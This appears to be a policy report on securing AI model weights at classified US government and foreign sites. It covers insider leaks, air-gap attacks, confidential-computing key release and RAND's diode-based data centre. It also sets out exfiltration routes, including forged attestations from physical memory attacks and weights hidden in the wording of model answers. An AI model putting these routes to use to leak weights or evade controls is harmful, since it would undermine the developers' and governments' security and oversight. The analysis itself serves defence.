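Sensitive information could also reach developers even if their models aren't trained on classified data. According to The Intercept, the 2025 agreements allowed companies to receive briefings on operations and threats, as well as test datasets for military uses. A foreign intelligence service might therefore find more of interest in a developer's offices, but the developer would also have more reason to protect them.

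### An illustrative count of copies and transfers

The Department has not said how many installations its policy will produce. A simple calculation shows how quickly the number can grow, but every input is an assumption.

| Input | Value | Relation to the public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of closed models | 4 | OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have classified agreements; the fourth allows for another supplier |
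| Classification levels | 3 | The May announcement named two, IL6 and IL7; the third allows for a separate unclassified or more restricted environment |
| Sites per supplier at each level | 2 | One main site and one backup; the real number is undisclosed |
| Replacements of each model per year | 4 | One each quarter; the memorandum sets a deadline after each release but no yearly number |

Four suppliers at three levels with two sites each make 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 installations. If each receives a new model four times a year, staff have to transfer weights 24 × 4 = 96 times a year, or nearly twice a week. OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos required an armed escort, which would be hard to repeat at that rate. The Department would need a routine method, which an attacker could study.

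The results change in proportion to the inputs. Three suppliers, two levels and two sites would make 12 installations and 48 transfers a year. Updating the original 24 installations monthly would require 288 transfers a year. A supplier that offered two models at each site, as Google did when it added a Pro and a Flash model to GenAI.mil, would double its contribution to both totals.

If one supplier put a model on edge devices in 200 ships, vehicles and command posts, it would add more than eight times as many copies as all 24 installations combined. OpenAI's restriction on edge devices therefore affects the number of copies much more than the choice between one and two sites per level.

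The 24 installations would occupy only six sites if all four suppliers used the same two sites at each level. The Department would have fewer places to guard, but an attacker who gained full control of one might find four companies' models there. If the host received each model once per level and copied it to the backup site itself, only 48 of the 96 transfers would have to come from outside. The effect on total risk depends on the chance of theft per copy, which probably varies widely between sites.

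The count covers one current version per installation. If operators kept the previous version in case the new one failed, the number of stored sets of weights would rise from 24 to 48. Each replacement would then leave an older version to delete, so staff would have to carry out and record up to 96 deletions a year. The people installing new models would also have to keep track of the old ones, and the 30-day deadline applies only to installing new models.

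## How well classified networks have kept their contents in

People have carried some of the government's most closely held secrets out of classified networks. RAND cited breaches at several US intelligence agencies as evidence that an organisation can invest heavily in security and still suffer severe losses. The Pentagon's plan nevertheless assumes that a classified network is a safe place for a developer's weights.

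### Four losses to insiders

Court records and official reviews describe several large losses in some detail.

| Where and when | What left | Route | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1993–1997 | Programs and data for simulating nuclear weapons, about 806 megabytes | A scientist moved files to an unclassified system and copied them to tapes | Five to six years for the first files |
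| NSA, 2012–2013 | About 1.5 million documents, by a congressional committee's count | A contractor with administrator rights used removable media | About 10 months |
| CIA, 2016 | Hacking tools and related files, between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | A programmer copied backup files | About 11 months |
| NSA and other agencies, late 1990s–2016 | Papers and digital files, including classified ones | A contractor took them home | Up to two decades |

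The Los Alamos case involved Wen Ho Lee, who worked on programs that simulate nuclear explosions. In 1993 and 1994 he moved files from the classified part of the laboratory's computer system to an unclassified part, then copied them to portable tapes. He made another tape in 1997. The FBI had been investigating Lee since 1996 over a suspected leak of warhead secrets to China, but discovered the copying only in 1999, after the laboratory had fired him. A Justice Department review found that Lee had signed a form agreeing to monitoring, so agents could have examined his computer much earlier without a warrant. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defence information. Prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts and never showed that he gave the tapes to anyone. Lee said he had destroyed the missing tapes, and the FBI did not find them.

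Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered NSA systems in Hawaii, began copying documents in bulk in the summer of 2012, according to a review by the House Intelligence Committee. The agency learned the scale of the loss only after newspapers began publishing the documents in June 2013. The NSA responded with a programme to tighten control over its administrators, but in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access rights and had not consistently locked its server racks. An agency that hosted a model would depend on the same controls to protect the weights.

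The CIA's loss most resembles a theft of weights because of its possible size. In April 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the unit that built the agency's hacking tools, copied backup files from the unit's closed network. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017, and a jury convicted Schulte in 2022. A CIA task force estimated the loss at 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The range is presumably so wide because the agency kept poor records of what users did on the network. The upper figure is the size of 34 one-terabyte models. The task force also found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable media.

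Harold Martin, who worked for a series of contractors at the NSA and other agencies, took material home from the late 1990s until FBI agents searched his house in August 2016. Prosecutors estimated that his computers and drives held at least 50 terabytes, though the public record does not show how much of that was classified. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping defence information, and prosecutors did not charge him with passing it on.

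All four men had security clearances and took the material out on portable media or on paper, so isolation from the internet did not stop them. Routine monitoring did not expose any of the losses. Two became known when somebody published the stolen material, and the FBI uncovered the other two during investigations that had begun for other reasons. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have no reason to publish it. The CIA task force acknowledged that if Schulte had secretly given the files to a hostile state, the agency might still not have known about the loss.

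Some of these losses happened after the rules had become stricter. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main Secret network, and gave them to WikiLeaks. In response, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks in 2011 to set up programmes to detect insider threats. Snowden and Schulte copied their material after that order. These cases cannot be used to estimate the probability of theft at a particular site, because very many people have used classified networks without stealing anything and a well-run site may have learned from the failures. They do give a developer good reason to ask a host for evidence about its controls on administrators and portable drives, even when the network is classified.

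### Attacks from outside

Isolation works better against outsiders than against insiders, but attackers have crossed air gaps many times. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 ways to get at model weights. Its experts' estimates of how feasible such methods are varied widely, while they agreed much more about ordinary hacking.

Attackers usually depend on someone to carry their software across the gap. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed malicious programs built for isolated networks and counted 17 families over 15 years. All of them used USB drives, and the person carrying the drive may not know it is infected. ESET found no confirmed case of the more exotic techniques that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories, such as sending data by sound. RAND adds that a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, so a ban on unapproved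 drives has to cover accessories as well.

In a 2010 article in *Foreign Affairs*, William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, wrote that malicious code had spread through the military's unclassified and classified networks in 2008. It came from a flash drive that someone had plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the infection the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time. He did not say whether the agency got any classified data out.

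Getting data out of an isolated network is much harder than getting a program in, and sabotage requires only the second. The Stuxnet program, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, only had to reach the isolated computers that controlled them. A weight thief also has to get the model out, and a flash drive carrying a hidden program has room for many documents but probably not for a model. The thief would need someone to plug in a much larger drive, leave it there long enough to copy the weights, and then connect it to a computer that the thief could reach.

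The theft of design data for the F-35 fighter is some direct evidence that isolation helps. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2009 that hackers had copied several terabytes of this data from contractors' computers. That is roughly the size of a frontier model's weights. According to the people the Journal interviewed, the hackers could not reach the most sensitive data because it was on computers with no internet connection. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a remote attacker taking terabytes from a US classified network.

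The lack of a public case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore warned that anyone who relies only on detected operations will systematically underestimate the most capable attackers.

### Senator Warner's claim about Mythos

In June 2026 a US senator claimed that Claude Mythos, an AI model, had defeated the defences of nearly every classified system. Anthropic supplies the model only to vetted organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If the claim were literally true, classified networks would protect a model's weights far less than their reputation suggests.

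Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. The remark was brief, and Warner made it while arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing titled "AI and the American Dream" (Huamani, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Much of the hearing concerned other subjects, including Senator Elizabeth Warren's questions about chip exports to China and the AI industry's debts (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026).

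The remark spread after *The Economist* quoted it, and some people on social media took it to mean that Mythos had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said it would be a mistake to take it literally. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions" and regretted leaving out such caveats.

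On 23 June, Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) gave a more limited account. It quotes an unnamed US official who confirmed that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test highly secure government systems. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to questions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

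To steal model weights, an attacker must find a vulnerability, exploit it, reach the machine that holds the weights, and get the file out. The official's account supports the claim that Mythos found vulnerabilities. Warner's words, if Rudd meant them literally, would also support the claim that it exploited them. Neither man mentioned anyone removing data, and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) notes that nobody has claimed a real compromise of any system. The agencies were testing their own defences, so they could have given Mythos a starting point inside the network. A foreign service would first have to cross the air gap, and without a connection to the network it could not direct a model's attack step by step.

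Both accounts are thinly sourced. Warner was passing on what a general had told him, and the Associated Press relied on one official. No agency appears to have since published a technical account of which systems were involved, what access the testers started with, or how serious the flaws were. The official's version is more believable because it is more specific and less sweeping. It is still worrying, because these systems hold some of the government's most sensitive data and defenders had presumably been looking for flaws in them for years.

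In a letter asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic's models, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", the Associated Press reported. They had a reason to play down the danger, since they wanted to keep using the models. The UK's AI Security Institute had judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web. But if the letter was right, that would be worse for classified networks, because attackers could find similar flaws with models that are easier to obtain, including ones they can download and run in private.

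It is unclear whether the classified networks held Mythos's weights during the test. The Next Web reported that the NSA was authorised to keep using Mythos on those networks, which would normally require a copy there. But Anthropic disabled the model for all customers on 12 June to comply with a government order, and Reuters relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access. Anthropic cannot switch off the Claude Gov models it has delivered to the Defense Department, so if the NSA lost Mythos because Anthropic turned it off, the agency was probably using the company's own service. The NSA might instead have had its own copy and stopped using it because of the dispute. In that case, one of the world's most valuable sets of weights was on networks whose defences had flaws that Mythos itself had found.

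### Faster patching, and an outage at the NSA

The agencies can fix the flaws a model finds, so a test like this may make their networks safer. But they must do so before attackers find the same flaws, which is difficult on a closed network because staff have to bring each patch in from outside, check it, and take systems offline to install it.

NSANet, the network on which NSA staff share Top Secret information, failed intermittently in November 2026, and the agency told employees to stagger their arrival at headquarters. ACS's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* quotes the agency's explanation that "scheduled routine maintenance" had caused a temporary degradation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the outage to patches for PHP, a free programming language that runs many public websites, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

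Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the outage and several others that month were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say* reports that the FBI's deputy director also saw no sign of malicious activity. A member of the committee accused Clayton of avoiding his questions, and Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation. But unnamed people familiar with the NSA incident supported Clayton's account of the PHP patches. An outage is in any case a poor sign of theft, because someone stealing weights would stay quiet. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that Chinese hackers inside the NSA's network would either destroy it or "sit there quietly".

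The outage is more useful as evidence about the software on classified networks. If NSANet depends on PHP, a serious flaw that someone finds in PHP on the open internet may also exist inside the NSA. An attacker can write a program to exploit it without seeing the network, and then needs only a way to get the program in. Clayton told the committee that the rate of patching was increasing, and warned that old systems were becoming obsolete faster. An isolated site that takes weeks to install a patch would leave the flaw open for those weeks, including on the machines that hold a model.

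### Why weights are harder to remove than documents

Most of the losses described above involved documents or small programs, and large model files are harder to remove in some ways. The table compares the cap of 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example with a portable drive assumed to write 500 megabytes a second, which good commercial drives can do.

| Material | Size | Time to leave under the cap | Time to copy to the drive |
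|---|---|---|---|
| A short report | 100 kilobytes | 15 minutes | Under a second |
| The Los Alamos files | 806 megabytes | 12 weeks | 2 seconds |
| The CIA files, low estimate | 180 gigabytes | 51 years | 6 minutes |
| A large model | 1 terabyte | 285 years | 33 minutes |
| The CIA files, high estimate | 34 terabytes | 9,700 years | 19 hours |

A cap on outgoing data that would keep a thief from removing a model for centuries would still let a secret report out in 15 minutes. Compressing the model would help the thief only a little. If the thief cut each weight from 16 bits to 4, the file would shrink to 250 gigabytes but still take about 71 years to remove.

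The last column is much less reassuring, because an insider who can attach a drive to a machine that holds the weights could copy a one-terabyte model during a lunch break. Schulte may have removed more data than that from a closed CIA network, and nobody noticed for 11 months. The cap protects the weights from an insider only if it applies to every way out of the machine, including drive ports, and the insider cannot switch it off.

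Documents are also harder to protect than weights because analysts have to read them. The network must display a document, and the analyst can then remember it, write it down or photograph it. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who worked on computer systems, shared secrets from a Top Secret network this way in 2022 and 2023, first by typing out what he had read and later by posting photographs of printed pages. Nobody could remove a model this way, since its users see only its answers. RAND points out that even most people who work with weights do not need the freedom to read the whole file. A host can therefore block nearly all copying of weights without disrupting ordinary work, which is impossible with documents.

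Copying a model should also be easier to detect than copying documents. Thousands of people open documents on a classified network every day, and Snowden's downloads were mixed in with that traffic. Few people have reason to copy a terabyte-sized file. But inference machines read the whole file whenever they load the model, and administrators copy it when they make a backup or install a new version. Staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every large transfer. A better alarm would check where the file was going and whether two people had approved the transfer. Frequent updates make detection harder, because an insider could make an extra copy on a day when large transfers are expected.

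### What a classified network supplies of RAND's list

Officials approve a site to hold classified data after considering the risks to the government's information, not to a company's model. Top Secret-grade protection is only one of many measures in RAND's SL5, which also includes everything from the lower levels. The table compares some of those lower-level measures with usual US practice, though individual sites may differ.

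| Measure | Lowest RAND level | At a classified site |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centre that only authorised people may enter | SL2 | Standard |
| Programme to detect insider threats | SL3 | Federal policy requires one |
| Ban on devices near the machines that hold the weights | SL4 | Standard for phones and other personal devices |
| Protection against eavesdropping and the faint signals that equipment gives off | SL4 | Common where Top Secret material is present |
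| Interface that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult | SL3 | The developer or host has to add it |
| Security tests that target the weights and include insiders | SL3 | Depends on what the testers are told to attack |
| Hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave | SL4 | The developer or host has to add it |
| Confidential computing, where available | SL4 | Depends on the hardware and how the host sets it up |

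The first four measures mostly keep unauthorised people away from the machines. They are expensive, and a private company would struggle to match a government site on them. The other four limit what someone can do after getting in, and accreditation does not guarantee them. A site could therefore meet a demanding part of SL5 while missing measures that RAND expects at SL3.

This gap applies to administrators. Under the NIST catalogue behind IL6, agencies should give people only the access they need, divide up sensitive duties and keep logs. But the administrator of an inference machine needs a great deal of access to keep it running. A security clearance means the government trusts this person with its secrets, and the government's rules then concentrate on keeping those secrets from people without a clearance or a need to know them. That process does not cover whether the administrator should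 be able to copy a company's model. RAND's SL3 benchmark, by contrast, assumes that an attacker may already be an insider and calls for two independent layers of security.

The officials who approve a system may also see little reason to add protection for the weights. As at Los Alamos, they care more about the government's own secrets than about a company's model, and an official with limited time and a 30-day deadline would sensibly worry more about the intelligence reports on the same network. A contract could change this by making the host answerable for the weights, but the public versions of the Pentagon's agreements do not show whether any of them does.

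A classified network can also be very large. SIPRNet connects military sites around the world, and most of its users have no involvement with the machines that would run a model. If the weights were on ordinary shared storage, an attacker who got into any part of the network could start looking for a way to reach them. The host can reduce this risk by putting the weights in a separate enclave that accepts only requests and returns only answers, and some designs isolate them even more strictly. This separation is harder on a machine such as Venado, where researchers run their own programs.

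Several of the missing measures are fairly cheap for a host that already has a guarded building and cleared staff. It can disable the drive ports on the inference machines, require two people to be present whenever anyone imports or copies a model, and send the logs to a separate team that the machines' administrators cannot overrule. These steps address the kinds of failure the CIA's task force found after the 2016 loss. Developers could require them before delivering a model, because they cannot protect a copy that an insider has already taken.

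## Gemini on customer premises and RAND's secure data centre: protecting weights at a government site

A developer that delivers weights to a government site usually has to trust the site's administrators not to copy them. Engineers can reduce the need for that trust in two ways. One is to encrypt the weights and have the machine decrypt them only in protected memory that its administrators cannot read. Google sells Gemini to governments and companies on hardware with this feature. The other way is to build a data centre for the weights with so few ways in and out that even a successful intruder would struggle to remove them. RAND published a design for such a data centre in August 2026.

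### Where Gemini runs outside Google

Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's cloud software in a customer's building. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The air-gapped version has no connection to Google and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software remotely. In both versions, Gemini runs on machines in a building that Google does not control.

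The US government had authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work by April 2025, according to *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro became generally available on it that August (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers air-gapped classified networks, and this product is the obvious way to fulfil it, though neither side has publicly confirmed that.

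Other governments use it too. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean agencies among the early adopters: the defence ministry's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies; GovTech, the digital-services agency; and HTX, which develops technology for the police and other security services. Germany's armed forces, the British Ministry of Defence and NATO's communications agency also announced agreements for Google's air-gapped cloud in 2025. Customers can run that cloud without Gemini, so these agreements do not show that the German, British or NATO organisations have the weights.

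The host may also be a contractor. Cirrascale, a cloud company, offers Gemini to public-sector and business customers in connected and air-gapped versions, so an agency that buys from it adds another host.

Even a friendly foreign government is a riskier host than a US agency. At a US site, American counter-intelligence has reason to help keep the weights from foreign spies. Google needs technical protection most at foreign government sites, because the host's own intelligence service might want a copy and could have as much time alone with the machine as it liked.

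### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything outside it, including the operating system and its administrators. The weights have to be readable somewhere, because computing on encrypted data is still far too slow for large models. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how to make the enclave the only place at the host's site where the weights are readable.

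1. The developer encrypts the weights before delivery and puts the decryption key in a separate key service. The encrypted file can then travel on a drive or sit on ordinary storage.

2. The host starts an enclave with an agreed program that can load and run a model. The hardware computes hashes of this program and of the software beneath it.

3. The enclave sends the key service an attestation, a list of these hashes signed with a secret key belonging to the hardware. It includes a new public key, whose private half only the enclave has.

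4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

5. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

An administrator who copies the disk gets only the encrypted file. But the agreed program can read the weights, so a flaw or hidden function in it could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want each party to be able to inspect the source code, build the program independently and confirm that the result matches the one in use. The key service must also reject old versions of the program. Otherwise, an attacker can run an old version with a known flaw, which will still pass the check, and use the flaw to steal the weights.

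AI chips complicate this, because they are separate from the main processor and need the weights in their own memory. The protection can cover some of them, and SiliconANGLE reported that Google's product supports confidential computing on both the main processor and the AI chips. A large model also needs several AI chips at once, and data passes between them. The guide does not cover those links, but the draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires the chips to encrypt them.

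Confidential computing can protect the customer's data from the host, the developer's weights from the customer, or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent goals that need separate designs. Google's marketing mostly emphasises protecting the customer's data. Nvidia, which makes the AI chips, is more explicit about protecting the model. In *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, Hecht presents the technology as a way to protect Gemini itself from unauthorised access and tampering.

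### Who holds the key

This protection depends on the security of the service that manages the decryption key. The easiest option is the host cloud's own key service, but the host may then be able to reach the key. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account on that cloud can also change the rule that controls access to the key and decrypt the weights without an enclave.

The developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine. The enclave then needs a network connection to the developer, and the developer has to build a secure key service, which is difficult. A third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 benchmarks as effectively requiring this option at SL4 and SL5. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage, though, so the key is lost when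 the power goes off unless engineers find another way to preserve it.

The connected version of Gemini depends on regular contact with Google. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, Google is responsible for the software, while the customer buys and maintains the hardware, a single server of a fixed design with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The customer sends Google the server's identifying details, and a Google technician visits to install the software.

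Gemini then runs in confidential virtual machines, enclaves that each contain a whole virtual computer. According to Google Cloud, the server needs a constant internet connection so that attestation can continue while the model runs. If the connection is lost for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. A thief who took the server would gain little from that half hour, because unplugging the server would immediately clear its working memory and leave only the data on its disks.

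Google Cloud does not say who holds the key to the weights, but Google presumably controls it, since the model cannot run for long without Google's approval. The documentation lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the only supported model, although Sambi announced previews of newer Flash models for connected customers in April 2026. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so a thief at a connected site would probably not get the company's best model.

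A military customer would object that this design needs a connection that an air-gapped network cannot have, and that it lets Google stop the model by ending contact. The Pentagon accused Anthropic of having this kind of remote control over Claude.

### Releasing a key without a connection

The air-gapped version cannot check in with Google every half hour. Google does not appear to have published how that version proves its software is genuine, or who holds its keys. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* covers delivery of the platform software, which the customer downloads elsewhere and carries in on a portable drive. The customer then computes a checksum, a short value derived from the file, and compares it with the expected one. This detects tampering only if the attacker could not also change the expected value. One of the two permitted methods, MD5, is weak, since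 researchers showed in 2004 that two different files can have the same MD5 value.

The table describes several general ways to release a key on a closed network. Google may or may not use any of them.

| Arrangement | What happens after a restart | What an attacker at the site could try |
|---|---|---|
| A key service at the site | It checks the enclave and releases the key automatically | Take over the key service, or add a malicious program to its approved list |
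| A courier brings the key | The model stays off until the courier arrives | Copy the key on the way, or recruit the courier |
| The chip seals the key so that only approved software on that machine can recover it | The model restarts without outside help | Work on the machine indefinitely, since nobody can withdraw the key remotely |

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key service only when an enclave needs to load the weights. The courier is an extreme version of this. It gives the developer a say in every restart, but a crash at night could leave analysts without the model until someone with the right clearance arrived. A military customer would probably prefer to have the key service on site or to use the sealed key.

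Both of those options reduce the developer's control. A developer with a live connection can withhold the key from a machine that starts behaving oddly, and can stop trusting a model of processor as soon as researchers find a serious flaw in it. At an isolated site, the old approval remains valid until somebody carries in an updated list, and the people who would have to install it are the ones the system was meant to restrain.

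### Physical attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the server.

- Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used a circuit board with about $50 of parts, placed between the processor and its memory. It defeated protections from both Intel and AMD on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.
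- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded encrypted traffic between an Intel processor and DDR4 memory. The researchers used the recording to recover the secret key that the machine used for attestation.
- TEE.fail, by researchers from the same universities and a security company, extended this approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It worked against Intel and AMD processors.

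Recovering an attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory. With the key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine enclave. A key service that relies on the forged attestation then sends the attacker's computer the key that decrypts the weights. TEE.fail also showed that forged attestations could undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips, which relies partly on the main processor being genuine.

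Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia said that physical security at the site, together with the existing technical checks, reduces the risk. These replies are consistent with what Thiergart and colleagues concluded, that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Google Cloud, by contrast, says enclaves are designed to protect their contents even from users with physical access to the machine, and gives Intel's SGX as an example. The manufacturers' more modest account deserves more weight because they designed the protections and the published attacks support it.

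The server for Google's connected version uses DDR5 memory and Intel's SGX attestation, so it resembles the systems that TEE.fail attacked. TEE.fail did not demonstrate an attack on Gemini, and Google may have further defences. For example, it collects each server's identifying details before installation and could refuse to release a key to any other machine. That would stop an attacker who had taken an attestation key from an unrelated server, but it would do much less against the customer, who has the registered server and could try to extract its attestation key.

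The party that has the machine is therefore the hardest to exclude. An outsider would have to get past the guards, open a server, attach equipment and work undisturbed. The owner can do all of this without hurrying, and a connected customer does the maintenance, so it has ordinary reasons to open the server.

Confidential computing is still well suited to a classified US site, because each addresses the other's main weakness. The site's guards, locked racks and door searches restrict physical access to the hardware. An enclave restricts administrators, who could otherwise read everything on a machine from a keyboard. The main remaining threats are an insider with time alone at the hardware and the government itself. The combination offers much less protection when a foreign state hosts the machine, because that state could order its own guards to stand aside.

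### Building the data centre around the weights

RAND calls its design a secure inference data centre. The design is meant to reach SL5 and to protect the algorithms and the users' data as well as the weights. It relies on dividing the system into strictly separate zones, connecting them with one-way links, and proving mathematically that the most critical components work as intended.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by a RAND researcher and a systems-safety specialist (Comer and Young, 2026), appears to describe the same project and explains the reasoning behind its design. Comer and Young began with the losses the centre must prevent, then removed every step and feature it did not need. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside" and that it was more useful to think of the centre as a factory, with a few kinds of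 material going in and a few products coming out.

The one-way links are called data diodes. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so changing the software cannot reverse the flow. A data centre with these parts could handle a request roughly as follows.

1. A user types a question. A gateway converts it into a fixed format, such as plain text up to a certain length.

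2. An inbound diode carries it into a receiving zone. A small checking program there discards anything that does not fit the format.

3. The request passes to the inference zone, the only one with the weights. The model computes an answer and hands the text to a separate output zone, which cannot read the weights.

4. A second checker tests the answer's format and length. An outbound diode then sends it to the user, no faster than a fixed rate.

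The inbound diode cannot carry the weights out, but an attacker who took over the inference zone could try to send pieces of them through the outbound diode in place of answers. To prevent this, the centre relies on the separate output zone, the second checker and the rate limit. The diodes make the attack harder because the attacker has no direct two-way connection to the outside, and so has to disguise commands as requests and stolen data as answers.

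Engineers use formal verification to prove that a program or circuit meets its written specification for every possible input, which ordinary testing cannot do. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system core that researchers verified in 2009. Proving its roughly 9,000 lines of code correct took about 20 person-years. The software that runs a modern AI model is far larger, so nobody could realistically prove all of it correct, but a checker that accepts only short plain text is small enough to verify. Even a perfect proof covers only what the specification includes, and an attacker may find something the specification's writers left out.

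### How much the outgoing link can leak

A limit on the outgoing link protects a busy data centre less than a quiet one, because the busy one has to send out more data. Suppose an average answer has 500 tokens, or about 2 kilobytes of text. RAND's 2024 example of 400 kilobytes an hour would then allow only 200 answers an hour, too few for a large agency. The table shows the effect of raising the limit, both for a one-terabyte model and for a copy compressed to a quarter of that size. It assumes the best case for the thief, in which stolen data takes up the whole link.

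| Answers per hour | Limit needed | Time to remove 1 terabyte | Time to remove 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 71 years |
| 10,000 | 20 megabytes an hour | 5.7 years | 17 months |
| 100,000 | 200 megabytes an hour | 7 months | 7 weeks |

At the busiest site, the limit alone would not be enough, because a thief could remove the compressed copy in seven weeks. But the thief would have to replace every genuine answer during that time, and users would notice within minutes. To stay hidden, the thief would have to leave the answers readable and encode the weights in small choices of wording. If each token could hide one bit, a 500-token answer would carry 500 bits of stolen data instead of 16,000. At 100,000 answers an hour, removing the compressed copy would then take about four and a half years, and removing the full model about 18 years. The thief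 would also need someone to collect the answers from the agency's network, which may be classified.

One bit per token is only a rough assumption, but the calculation suggests that neither the limit on data nor the check on its form is enough alone. It also gives operators a reason to keep answers short. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area, since the reasoning is often much longer than the answer and most users don't need it.

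### What the design costs its users

RAND accepts that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. Comer and Young give more detail, describing an intermittent service that tolerates delay, with custom equipment, no networking, strict limits on what people may carry in, and very few staff on site.

The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, which conflicts with keeping the software fixed. Engineers could sometimes load new weights into the same program. But developers often change a model's structure as well, and the centre would then need new software, new tests and possibly new proofs. Any flaw in the fixed software would also remain until the operators were ready to replace the affected part.

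The centre's limited connectivity restricts what the model can do. An analyst who wants a summary of one report would lose little. But an AI agent that searches databases, runs programs and reads the results might exchange hundreds of messages with other systems during one task, and each would have to pass through the checkers and diodes. The centre would therefore suit answering questions much better than running agents, which military users increasingly want.

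With few people allowed inside, a failed chip might have to wait for a scheduled visit, so the centre would need spare machines. Intermittent service is also poorly suited to emergency response, which RAND recommends as a use alongside national security and pilot projects. Emergency workers would benefit from a system that keeps running when the internet fails, but only if it is available when they need it.

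RAND thinks the design could be built today with proven technologies, but it also recommends that organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. Nobody appears to have shown that these technologies work together around a large cluster of AI chips. RAND started the project on its own initiative and funded it partly with philanthropic grants, so the study is not evidence that any agency plans to build such a centre.

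### The SL5 Standard's more flexible approach

The draft SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, addresses the same attackers but covers a developer's whole protected network. It has to allow training and experiments that RAND's fixed design would rule out. It specifies 43 controls in ten families from the US government's general catalogue and sets requirements for buildings. The task force behind the standard has a target date of 2028 or 2029, by which it wants a prepared developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months.

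This first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Inside the enclaves that hold the weights, machines may run only tested and signed code, and nobody may write programs interactively. Two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times. The racks need shielding that weakens stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Staff who need to move out more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. Researchers can still run experiments on the closed network outside the enclaves.

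The draft requires more of AI chips than current products offer. A chip must keep the host computer out of its memory by itself, resist physical tampering and run only authorised code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's enclave for part of this. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might leak data by combining operations that are individually harmless and approved. Chip designers need years to add such protections, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time.

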